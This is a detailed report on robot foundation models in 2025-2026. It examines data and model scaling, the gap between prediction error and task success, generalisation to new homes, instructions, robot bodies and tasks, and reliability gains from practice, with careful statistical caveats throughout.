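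The second version also had a different design and a stronger pretrained backbone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. Still, a team that tripled its data and improved the model might have hoped for better results. This suggests that a steady scaling curve within one experiment doesn't guarantee a similar gain from one release to the next.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, has the clearest results for success rates. The main model was trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings made with hand-held grippers. Repeating the training at that scale required too much expensive computing, so the scaling experiments used about 20,000 hours. The team pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, half or all of those hours, then gave each version the same further training on robot data. They tested each version without additional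 training on four tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa. The robot data included these tasks, but the places and objects in the tests were absent from training.

| Pretraining on hand-held recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of data raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, and the next 17,500 raised it by 22. Over that second stretch, the data grew eightfold and the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%. If failures followed a power law with no floor, the exponent was about 0.3, so the illustrative figure used earlier is realistic in at least this case. On the same curve, halving the failure rate again would take about 200,000 hours in total.

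Larger models also succeeded more often. When trained on all 20,000 hours, the smallest model (2.6 billion parameters) had a success rate of 61%, the 5-billion-parameter model 75% and the largest (10.5 billion) 79%. The biggest improvement was on the shoe task, where success rose from 58% to 75% to 92%. Those rates match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 trials, but they could also come from a larger number of trials. If the team ran only 12 per model, chance could account for much of the difference between neighbouring sizes.

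These success rates are much higher than LingBot-VLA's, but they don't show that Xiaomi's robot is better. It was tested on four household tasks that appear in the training data, while LingBot-VLA was tested on 100 varied tasks. When Xiaomi's team ran their model on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks, it succeeded 13.9% of the time, the best score in their comparison.

### What pretraining adds to a single task

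*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* describes policies that the Toyota Research Institute pretrained on about 1,700 hours of data, which covered more than 500 of the institute's own tasks as well as public recordings. The team fine-tuned these policies on individual tasks and compared them with policies of the same design trained from scratch on that task alone. The comparison matters commercially because a company that needs a robot for one job could skip pretraining and record more demonstrations of that job instead.

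The comparison covered about 1,800 real trials and tens of thousands of simulated ones, and it was unusually careful. The testers didn't know which policy was running, and the team tried every policy from one starting arrangement before moving on to the next. The team put the objects back in the same positions each time by matching the scene to a picture laid over the live camera image.

On tasks that had been part of pretraining, the fine-tuned policies did better overall than the single-task ones, though the difference on individual tasks was often too small to detect. In simulation, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the team changed the conditions. Pretraining therefore seems to have helped most when conditions changed. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did about as well as the single-task policies in simulation,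 but it was clearly worse in 3 of 8 comparisons on real robots.

The team also designed long tasks that were absent from pretraining, such as slicing an apple and fitting a rotor to a bicycle. The single-task policy never set a breakfast table successfully, while the pretrained one sometimes did. On this task, a pretrained policy given just 15% of the demonstrations outscored a single-task policy trained on all of them. Across five long tasks in simulation, pretrained policies needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match policies trained from scratch.

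The pretrained policy earned clearly more partial credit on four of the five long real-robot tasks, but had a clearly higher success rate on only two.

The TRI LBM Team also had to rely on partial credit when it varied the amount of pretraining, because success rates on the five long tasks were too low to separate the policies. The team pretrained policies on a quarter, half or all of the institute's tasks, and on all of them plus the public data. It then ran 1,000 simulated trials for each combination of pretraining and fine-tuning data. When fine-tuning data was scarce, average partial credit rose with each increase in pretraining. The team suggests that less pretraining might be enough when there are plenty of demonstrations of the task itself. Because the team varied the number of tasks, the quantity and variety of the data increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

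The statistics cover chance variation between trials but not between training runs, and a second run on the same data could produce a somewhat better or worse policy. After finishing the tests, the team also discovered a data-processing error in pretraining that may have made the pretrained policies perform worse. Neither weakness seems large enough to overturn the main result.

### From smaller errors to finished tasks

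A scaling law for prediction error is useful to a robot's owner only if reducing the error helps the robot finish more tasks. Three of these projects measured both prediction error and task completion.

| Project | What changed | Prediction error | Results on a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua team, pouring | More places and objects | Fell steadily | Score rose steadily |
| Tsinghua team, pouring | More objects in one place | Rose at 16 objects | Score rose |
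| Tsinghua team, pouring | Full instead of partial fine-tuning of the image network | Rose from 0.0049 to 0.0060 | Score rose from 0.72 to 0.90 |
| Xiaomi | 2,500 to 20,000 hours of pretraining | Fell clearly | Success rose from 53% to 75% |
| Xiaomi | 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters | Fell slightly | Success rose from 61% to 79% |
| Generalist | More pretraining data | Fell on all 16 task sets | Average success rose |

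When the Tsinghua team varied places and objects together, prediction error and score had a correlation of −0.98, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. When the team varied only the objects, the correlation weakened to −0.73. The third row is the most troubling, because the method with the lower prediction error produced the robot that performed worse. The team concluded that prediction error was useful for spotting policies with obvious faults but not for reliably ranking policies.

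Xiaomi's results show that similar gains in success can come with different reductions in prediction error. Prediction error varied less between the three model sizes than between the amounts of data, which Xiaomi's team took to mean that data was the main bottleneck. But the largest model succeeded 18 percentage points more often than the smallest, close to the gain from eight times the data. Judging by prediction error alone would have underestimated the value of a larger model.

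The same uncertainty applies to results that nobody tested on a robot. Wu and colleagues found that LingBot-VLA 2.0 had a lower prediction error when part of it used a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of the network's parameters at a time. They did not report the same comparison on robots, so it is unclear whether the design helps a robot finish more tasks.

The two measures diverge for several reasons. Prediction error is an average over every moment of a recording, and for most of those moments the arm is moving through empty air. A model could predict these stretches better and still close its gripper a centimetre too early. The test also uses situations that a person reached while demonstrating the task. A robot that drifts off course ends up in situations outside the recordings, and a small average error is weak evidence that it can recover from them.

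A policy can receive a large error for a good movement, such as going around a bottle on the right when the person in the recording went left. Generalist therefore also uses a second measure, reverse KL divergence, which gives a policy credit for spreading its predictions over several possible movements. Datasets sometimes rank very differently on the two measures. On Generalist's group of application tasks, one of its eight pretraining datasets gave the worst prediction error and the best reverse KL divergence.

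Even when prediction error closely tracks a robot's mistakes, it can fall smoothly while the robot's success rate jumps. Suppose a robot fails at 20% of steps, and this rate halves with every tenfold increase in data, as it would with an exponent of 0.3. If steps fail independently and the robot can't repair its mistakes, its success rate on whole tasks would change as follows.

| Data | Failures per step | Success on a one-step task | Success on a 20-step task |
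|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 80% | 1% |
| 10× | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| 100× | 5% | 95% | 36% |
| 1,000× | 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% |

Ten tests of the long task at the start would most likely produce no successes. After two more rounds of data collection, the robot would seem to have acquired a new ability, although its individual steps had improved at the same rate throughout. On the one-step task, the same improvement looks like levelling off.

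Sudden improvements of this kind appear in published results. Sartor and Thompson found that robots went from no successes to some in 18 of 275 series as the data grew, and in 10 of 125 series as the model grew. Performance on Xiaomi's shoe task rose from 0% without pretraining on hand-held recordings to 75% with all 20,000 hours of them.

Success can also stall while the error keeps falling. If a plug fits only when the robot places it within a millimetre, the robot will keep failing to insert it as its typical error shrinks from eight millimetres to four and then to two. If the gripper blocks the cameras' view of the socket, more recordings from the same cameras may improve every other part of the movement but still leave the success rate at zero.

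## Unfamiliar homes and new tasks, 2025 to 2026

Most robots in the scaling studies did chores from their training data, often in new rooms. Between April 2025 and November 2026, several teams tested robots in situations less like their training. A test can give a robot an unfamiliar place, object, wording, body or task, and the difficulty generally rises in that order. A policy that has wiped other counters has to recognize the counter in a new kitchen and adjust a movement it has learned. If nobody has demonstrated how to use an appliance, the policy has to choose the movements and their order.

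### New places: π0.5

π0.5 came out in April 2025. The announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), describes doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting as a bigger challenge for robots than feats of agility. Its training data included about 400 hours of chores recorded on wheeled robots in about 100 real homes, or roughly four hours per home. Other data came from stationary robots, laboratory recordings of related tasks, web pictures with text, and people talking a robot through chores one step at a time.

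In the most informative experiment, the team trained versions of the model on recordings from 3 to 104 homes, then tested them in rooms they had not been trained on, with chores such as putting dishes in a sink. Average scores rose with the number of homes. The version trained on all 104 did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test rooms.

That last comparison helps show the limit of what training in more homes could achieve. If a robot does equally well in familiar and unfamiliar rooms, its remaining failures must have causes other than unfamiliarity, such as a poor grasp, and training in another hundred homes would probably not remove them. π0.5 showed that a robot could do chores in a new home after practising them elsewhere, but because the scores gave partial credit, they did not show that it could do them dependably.

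### New places and objects: Helix 2.5

Seventeen months later, the humanoid maker Figure ran a larger test of the same kind with a model called Helix 2.5. Its chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026).

Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes, but on chores it had been trained to do. According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), Figure fine-tuned a separate policy for each of three chores on recordings from other places, then used the same policies unchanged in all 30 homes. The robot used the sofas, beds and tables already there, while Figure brought toys, towels and bedding that were absent from the fine-tuning data. An AI model checked for overlaps with that data, and people reviewed the results. Because each policy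 did only one chore, the test provides little evidence of how well the robot follows instructions.

Figure compared these policies with versions of the same design that had received the same fine-tuning but no pretraining.

| Chore | Required for success | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
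| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the total without pretraining as 9%, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.

The robot got no credit for an unfinished chore, and an attempt failed if somebody had to step in for safety. The time limits were generous. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) lists them as one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. Figure set these rules beforehand and ran the evaluations blind.

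With 420 attempts, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The Wilson interval for the pretrained policies is 52% to 61%, though the real uncertainty is somewhat greater because attempts in the same home share conditions such as a low bed or a cramped bedroom. These are also company figures that have not been peer reviewed, as Gulf News points out.

A smaller rise in skill can produce a sevenfold rise in finished chores. Suppose there are 14 toys and the robot succeeds or fails at each one independently. It needs an 81% success rate per toy to clear them all 5% of the time, and 94% to clear them all 40% of the time. Cutting failures per toy by two thirds therefore raises success on the whole chore eightfold. On the same assumption, success per towel rose from 54% to 89%, which is still a large improvement.

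The pretraining data came from Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday activities, which Figure gathers through a smartphone app and wearable cameras. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, more than 44,000 people a week were contributing, and the app was processing 30 minutes of new video every second. That is about 300,000 hours a week before any filtering, nearly twice what Micro1 receives in a month. Each 1,000 hours contains 373 different tasks and 116 different places. Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* later reported over 86,000 weekly contributors and about 35 minutes of video a second. The number of contributors had nearly doubled, while the flow of video had grown by about a sixth.

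Figure says that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.90% of Index, which it takes as evidence that the result does not depend on one overrepresented chore. But at the earlier upload rate, 1.9% of one week's video is more than 5,000 hours, so the model may have trained on a very large number of examples of bed-making.

The controlled comparison shows that Index helped, but it probably exaggerates how much a typical robot team would gain. The policies without pretraining started from random numbers, whereas most teams now start from a vision-language model, as Figure did with the earlier Helix 02. The test of RT-2 without web pretraining had the same problem. Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy that had trained on recordings from its own test site. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5 matched the earlier policy's success rate with half as much task-specific data, in homes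 it had never entered. This second comparison is more relevant to a buyer, although the two systems differ in more than their pretraining.

Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, covering an eightfold range, and found that prediction error fell each time the data doubled. Results from the smaller runs predicted the largest run's error almost exactly. However, the forecast extended only one doubling ahead, and lower prediction error doesn't reliably mean that a robot will finish more chores.

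### Labels that make bad recordings useful

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7, which it released in April 2026, on new wording, robot bodies and tasks as well as new homes. The model has about 5 billion parameters and controls the robot in much the same way as its predecessors. The main change is that the prompt now specifies how to do a task as well as what to do.

Suppose a team has 100 recordings of towel folding. In 60 of them the robot folds slowly and carefully, in 20 it folds quickly and neatly, and in 20 it drops the towel. A policy trained on all of them with the instruction "fold the towel" learns to reproduce the whole mixture, including the drops. Teams usually delete the poor recordings to avoid this. π0.7's developers kept and labelled them, so that the policy could learn what fast, slow, neat and clumsy folding look like. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies fast,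 neat folding.

Ai and colleagues describe six parts of the prompt.

| Part | In training | When the robot is working |
|---|---|---|
| Task and subtask | "Clean the kitchen", then "open the fridge door" | A planning model or a person supplies each subtask |
| Subgoal images | Pictures of the scene a few seconds later or at the end of the subtask | An image generator makes them |
| Speed | Length of the recording, in bins of 500 steps | Shorter than about 85% of recordings of the task |
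| Quality | A person's score from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot made an error in this segment | Always "false" |
| Control mode | Joint angles or gripper positions | Chosen in advance |

On a robot that takes 50 steps a second, a speed label of 2,000 steps means 40 seconds. The mistake label applies to a segment of a recording, so the policy can still learn a good reach from an attempt that ended badly. It can also learn from failures how to recover, as π0 did from clumsy demonstrations.

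During training, the computer randomly removes parts of the prompt, so the policy learns to work without them. This also makes it possible to exaggerate the effect of a label. At each step of flow matching, the policy can calculate one direction with the labels, *d*(labels), and another without them, *d*(none). It then uses

*d*(labels) + β[*d*(labels) − *d*(none)]

where β sets the strength of the exaggeration. The team used values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2. If one number in the direction is 5 with the labels and 4 without them, and β is 1.3, the policy uses 5 + 1.3 × 1 = 6.3. It moves further towards fast, clean behaviour than the labels alone would take it.

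Subgoal images supply details that are awkward to put into words. For example, a picture of a gripper on a fridge handle shows where to grip it, which the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify. A 14-billion-parameter image generator takes the current camera images and the subtask and draws what the cameras should see afterwards. It draws new images when the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. Because it was trained on web images and videos of people, it can show the policy a sensible result for an object that no robot has handled.

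Subgoal images show the desired result, which makes the movement much easier to predict, so the team included them in only a quarter of the training examples. The team also trained the model on both real and generated images, because generated images contain mistakes that real photographs don't.

The best evidence for the labels comes from an experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts. The team ranked its recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them, each time with and without labels. Adding lower-ranked recordings could make the robot worse without labels, but with labels it kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average recording got worse. The experiment covered one familiar task, so the benefit could differ elsewhere. Labeling also requires people to score the recordings and mark the mistakes.

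π0.7 also learned from robots' own attempts, including those of the π*0.6 specialists, which had practised individual tasks. When the team left out the recordings from its robot evaluations, the model did worse on laundry, espresso and box building. Some of π0.7's dexterity is therefore inherited from policies that had already become good at particular jobs.

### New wording

In March 2025, Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics, a policy built on its Gemini language model, with new instructions, objects, scenery and movements. The company reported that the policy achieved more than twice the average score of other vision-language-action models.

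π0.7's broadest language test took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. There were 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying, using furniture or cleaning up a spill. One run through all of them therefore involves between 42 and 84 instructions. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 followed a much larger share than π0.5 or the intermediate π0.6. They counted individual instructions, so a high score does not mean that the robot usually finished a scenario.

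π0.7 had trained on so many instructions that it is hard to know how new those were. The team therefore wrote some deliberately odd ones for objects on an office desk. All the models succeeded with ordinary requests such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did much better than its predecessors when asked for the object one would use to eat soup, or for the fruit on the largest plate, and subgoal images improved its performance further.

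In the hardest language tests, the team told π0.7 to do the opposite of what its training data showed. Robots clearing a table in that data always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the team told π0.7 to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. A policy that had learned to ignore the instruction and act on what it sees would still put the dishes in the tub. π0.7 did much better than the older models at this task and at moving food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training data only showed food being moved from a fridge to a microwave. It needed the subgoal images to succeed at the microwave task, which suggests that it still sometimes follows pictures better than sentences.

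### New bodies

Google DeepMind reported that with Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, tasks recorded only on a pair of small tabletop arms also worked on a humanoid and on a pair of larger arms. It reported that tasks transferred in the other direction too.

The π0.7 team tested how well skills transferred between increasingly different pairs of robots. Recordings of table setting came from several kinds of robot, and all the models could do it on a two-armed robot. The only recordings of putting a bag in a backpack came from a pair of UR5e arms, which are long, heavy industrial arms. On a smaller robot, π0.5 did this task very poorly, while π0.6 and π0.7 did it well. The recordings of putting a shirt in a bag came from the small two-armed robot, and π0.7 did clearly better than the other models when the team tested the task on a single UR5e arm. The small robot holds the bag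 open with one arm and inserts the shirt with the other, which a single arm cannot do, so π0.7 lifted the shirt and placed it in the bag from above.

The hardest transfer was folding shirts. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry on the small robot but never on the larger UR5e pair. Operators of the small robot tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it. π0.7 instead had the UR5e arms grip the cloth from straight above, which suited the arms' position beside the table.

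The team then asked ten of its most experienced operators, who had an average of 375 hours at the controls, to fold shirts with the UR5e arms for the first time. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 80% for π0.7, and earned slightly more partial credit (90.9% compared with 85.6%).

This is an impressive result, but "a new robot" overstates how unfamiliar the arms were. π0.7 had trained on other tasks recorded with the same UR5e arms, although they were among the rarest robots in its data, so only the combination of robot and task was new. The operators were also making their first attempts and would presumably have improved with an afternoon's practice, while the policy would not improve without more training. The two success rates may also be close partly by luck. For example, 80.6% fits 29 successes in 36 attempts, which would give a confidence interval of 65% to 90%.

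### New tasks and the air fryer

π0.7 performed some short tasks for which Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped a pair of headphones and spun a desk fan. Each task takes one or two movements that resemble something the robot has done with another object.

Longer tasks are harder because the robot also has to find the right order. When Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without further help, it made several false starts and completed only part of the task. A person then watched the robot and coached it through the steps, telling it to grasp the handle with its left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with its right hand, put it in and close the drawer. π0.7 did much better with this coaching. Earlier models did very poorly even when coached because they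 could not follow the individual steps.

The coaching sessions then became training data for a planner. The planner receives the camera images, the task and the steps taken so far, and learns to give the instruction the coach gave next. With this planner, the robot worked alone and did roughly as well as with a live coach on all five tasks tested, which also included toasting a bagel. Nobody had to teach the robot by remote control. But the tasks were no longer new to the system, since a person had already coached it through each one.

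The team searched π0.7's training data to find where it had learned about air fryers. It found two recordings of a robot pushing an air fryer closed in a home, and some examples from the public DROID dataset, recorded on a different robot arm. Videos of people and datasets from outside the company also contained similar appliances in other contexts. The movements in the tests looked quite different from those in the closest recordings, so π0.7 was not simply replaying them. But the team could not trace exactly what informed the behaviour, and may have missed closer examples.

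The result is best understood as a recombination of familiar actions. π0.7 had already grasped many handles, opened many drawers and put many objects into containers. The person supplied the order of the steps, much as a language model had done for SayCan. RT-1 could also follow new combinations of familiar verbs and objects, but each command was for a single short action. π0.7 performed several actions in sequence on an appliance it had barely encountered, adjusting its grip as needed. None of these tests required a kind of movement absent from the training data, as a knot-tying test would for a robot that had never handled string.

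Another experiment tested whether varied data helped with the short new tasks. The team trained one model without the fifth of its robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both models had the same amount of data, but the one missing the varied fifth did significantly worse on every task. This comparison isolates the effect of variety better than RT-1's, in which the reduced datasets also differed in size.

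The experiment does not show why variety helped. Recordings of unusual tasks are more likely to include something close to the test, such as wiping a phone when the test is to wipe headphones. Removing them could hurt because the policy has learned less about objects in general, or because it has lost a few very similar examples. To find out which, the team would have to remove only the closest examples. The answer matters for forecasts because a robot that needs a near match for every task will always need more recordings.

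### General-purpose models without a trained robot policy

A general-purpose model that has already learned what an air fryer is might need much less robot data. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea at Stanford and Caltech by connecting GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model released in September 2026, to a Unitree G1 humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. Many humanoids use a vision-language model to plan, a trained VLA to turn the plan into commands, and a fast controller to move the body. HomeBody has no VLA; instead, Astra calls ready-made skills from a library, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer.

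The robot first explores the room, and Astra decides where to look. The software uses measurements from cameras and a laser scanner to build a digital copy of the kitchen. This copy acts as a memory, so Astra can account for objects that are out of view when it plans. Astra then chooses a skill and a target. If a hand misses its target, the skill tries another grip or moves the robot. If that fails too, the skill reports the problem to Astra, which makes a new plan. SayCan had no good way to detect such failures.

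In a kitchen it had never entered before, the robot gathered bags of coffee on the island and threw away cartons that had gone off. In another demonstration, a person said they had forgotten their medicine, and the robot searched its stored pictures, worked out which drawer to open and handed over the tablets.

The library handled nearly all the physical control. It kept the robot balanced, moved it across the room, worked out how to grasp a carton and moved the arm along a path that a laptop calculated. Astra decided what to do and where. To add a job such as folding a towel, someone would have to write or train a suitable skill, which is the problem that π0.7 and Helix 2.5 are meant to solve with data. HomeBody is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose model can plan and remember in an unfamiliar room, but not that such a model has learned to handle objects.

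The demonstrations also provide little evidence of reliability. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* notes that the team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen and that most of the videos run faster than real time. Part of the drawer sequence, including the failed attempts, plays at 14 times normal speed. The robot stands still while Astra computes, and its finger motors overheat in long sessions.

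Other tests gave Astra closer control of the movements. In one by the non-profit RoboCurve, which Berliner Zeitung reports at second hand, Astra used two robot arms to put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. Claude Fable 5.1, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, succeeded in 8. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts.

Astra was also briefly the highest-rated model on RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. This surprised many roboticists because Astra, unlike π0.5, had no robot-specific training stage. But RoboDojo is a simulated benchmark, and Xiaomi's model had led it while failing most of the time. Astra also paused for seconds before each movement. Sceptics quoted in the article object that it cannot react to sudden changes and is too large to run on the robot if the internet connection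 fails. Others think one large model could eventually both reason and control the robot well.

In the largest published comparison of such models, in November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine of them control a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model wrote and ran code, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the models had five practice runs per task, in which they could save instructions for later, before they were tested in scenes with a new layout and lighting.

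The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and GPT-6.2 Astra also earned full marks on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. If each task had ten attempts and full marks mean ten successes, those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts on the other six.

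Grasping was the main weakness. No model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 combined attempts the models put five dishes in a dishwasher rack. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

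Scores nevertheless rose quickly from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months before the benchmark, scored 46.1, 25 points below GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1 and its successor scored 57.5. These comparisons are like for like, and as far as the benchmark shows, the improvements required no new robot recordings. These gains may not carry over to real robots, because simulated grasping is unreliable.

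The software around the model can matter as much as the model. In another RoboCurve test, Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. RoboCurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for a new response to each. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts and typically took 4 minutes, or 80 seconds per bottle. The average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt, or about $4 per bottle.

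## Reliability and speed, 2025 to 2026

Helix 2.5 finished 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes, a large advance on 8% but still too low for a commercial laundry. Commercial customers want one job done thousands of times, quickly and with few calls for help. Between April 2025 and late 2026, several companies reported success rates of 99% or more on single repeated tasks. Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell robots or the models that run them. The companies also count different things, such as finished folds, items that pass a quality check, or time without human help.

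### Why copying leaves failures behind

A policy trained only on demonstrations makes small errors, such as closing the gripper slightly to one side of a handle. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025), the announcement of a model that learns from practice, explains how these errors compound. Each one makes the scene a little less like the demonstrations, so the policy is more likely to make a bigger error next, until the robot drops the object or gets stuck. In the company's experience, demonstrations alone easily bring a robot to about 50% success, but getting from there to near-perfect success is hard. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports, in an article about a competing model, DYNA-1, that foundation models tend to level off at about 80% on complex dexterous tasks, though this claim may come from DYNA-1's maker.

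Demonstrations also contain few examples of rare problems. For instance, flattened cardboard boxes sometimes stick together, and the robot has to put the extra one back. If that happens once in 100 attempts, 300 demonstrations will include about three examples. Adding more demonstrations would improve reliability slowly. With the exponent of about 0.3 that fits Xiaomi's results, raising a success rate from 90% to 99% would take about 2,000 times as much data.

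Copying limits speed as well, because the policy learns to move at its operators' pace.

The robot's own attempts are a natural source of training data because they contain the errors it needs to fix. But a policy that simply copied them would learn to repeat those errors, so either a person has to show the robot a better action or the training software has to work out which of its actions helped.

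### How π*0.6 learns from practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) present Recap, a method that uses both approaches, in a paper also titled π*0.6. They first pretrained a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on recordings of one task. The robot then attempted that task hundreds of times. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert took over the controls when the robot went wrong. These corrections teach the policy to recover from situations it actually gets into. They improve speed and fine detail less, because taking over interrupts the task and even experts vary in how well they intervene.

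The next step is to judge every action, including those in attempts that nobody corrected. A second network, the value function, takes the camera images and the instruction and predicts how much longer the robot needs to finish. (SayCan's value function estimated the chance of success.) In training, a moment 300 steps before a successful finish has a value of −300, and moments in a failed attempt have a much lower value. The software then rescales the values for each task, because some tasks take much longer than others.

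A change in value shows whether the robot's actions helped. If *V* is the value before rescaling, the advantage of the actions over *n* steps is

advantage = *V*(after) − *V*(before) − *n*

Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −80 + 100 − 10 = 10, because the robot did twenty steps' worth of work in ten. Now suppose a robot making espresso grasps the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle. The robot will not fail until it tries to fit the basket into the machine, but a good value function predicts more remaining steps as soon as the grip goes wrong. If the prediction rises from 100 steps to 140 over ten steps, the advantage is −140 + 100 − 10 = −50.

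The software labels actions above a threshold "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". It labels all of an expert's corrections positive. The policy trains on all of these actions. When the robot is working, its prompt always contains the positive label, much as π0.7's prompt always specifies the highest quality score. The team started each new round from the pretrained model instead of the latest version, which kept the policy from drifting.

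Amin and colleagues also tried two established reinforcement-learning methods, AWR and PPO, on the same practice data for folding T-shirts and shorts. Neither improved much on the policy trained on demonstrations, so the extra data does not explain the whole gain from Recap.

### Before and after practice

The team tested each policy after fine-tuning on demonstrations and again after practice. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished within a time limit.

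| Task | Time limit | Success after practice | Change in failures | Change in successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% | Small, as success was already high | Up about 50% |
| Button-up shirts, the test item for 11 kinds of laundry | 500 seconds | Below 90% | About halved | More than doubled |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | Over 90% | About halved | More than doubled |
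| Box assembly | 600 seconds | About 90% for folding and for labelling | Fell in both rounds | About doubled |

Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's success rates at 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder laundry. If the 75% figure describes the same policy, practice cut the failure rate on harder laundry from about 50% to 25%.

Most of the extra output in espresso making probably came from speed. If failures fell from 20% to 10%, for example, successes per attempt would have risen by only an eighth, so the robot would have needed nearly 80% more attempts an hour to double its output. Speed also affects reliability, since most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time.

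Physical Intelligence announced that practice more than doubled the success rate on espresso. A rate that more than doubled to above 90% must have started below 50%, so failures would have fallen at least fivefold. The paper reports a smaller improvement, with failures roughly halved, and this is the safer figure.

Folding T-shirts and shorts took two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections. Boxes took two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, and output fell after the first round and rose after the second. If every box attempt had lasted the full ten minutes, the practice would have taken 320 robot-hours, less than half the time QT-Opt needed to learn grasping. But people had to mark the attempts, correct some of them and reset the scene each time.

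Practice can also remove a specific fault. When a T-shirt lay flat in a certain way, the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

Physical Intelligence also ran the model for long stretches. The model made espresso for 13 hours, folded 50 new items of laundry in an unfamiliar home, and built and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. If each box had a 90% chance of success, 59 successes in a row would happen about twice in 1,000 runs. The robot may have done better in the factory than in the tests, or some boxes may have taken longer than ten minutes, which the tests would have counted as failures.

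### GEN-1, five months after GEN-0

When Generalist released GEN-1 in April 2026, it compared the model on three tasks with the November 2025 version of GEN-0 and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. Each GEN-1 policy used about one hour of robot data for its task. The last column of the table is 3 divided by the length of the run.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | GEN-1's run without intervention | Highest likely failure rate |
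|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% | Over 200 | 1.5% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | 200 | 1.5% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | 100 | 3% |
| Folding T-shirts | | | | 86 | 3.5% |
| Packing blocks | | | | 1,800 | 0.2% |

Generalist says that GEN-1 averages a 99% success rate on tasks where previous models achieve 64%, which is GEN-0's average on the first three tasks in the table. The failure rate on those tasks fell from 36% to 1%, a far larger reduction than at Physical Intelligence, where practice halved the robots' failure rate.

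The cause of the improvement is hard to identify. Average success rose from 19% for the version without pretraining to 64% for GEN-0, a comparison that isolates the effect of pretraining fairly well. But Generalist changed nearly everything between GEN-0 and GEN-1, listing more data and computing, better pretraining, new fine-tuning techniques, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model on the robot. The announcement doesn't describe any test that removes these changes one at a time.

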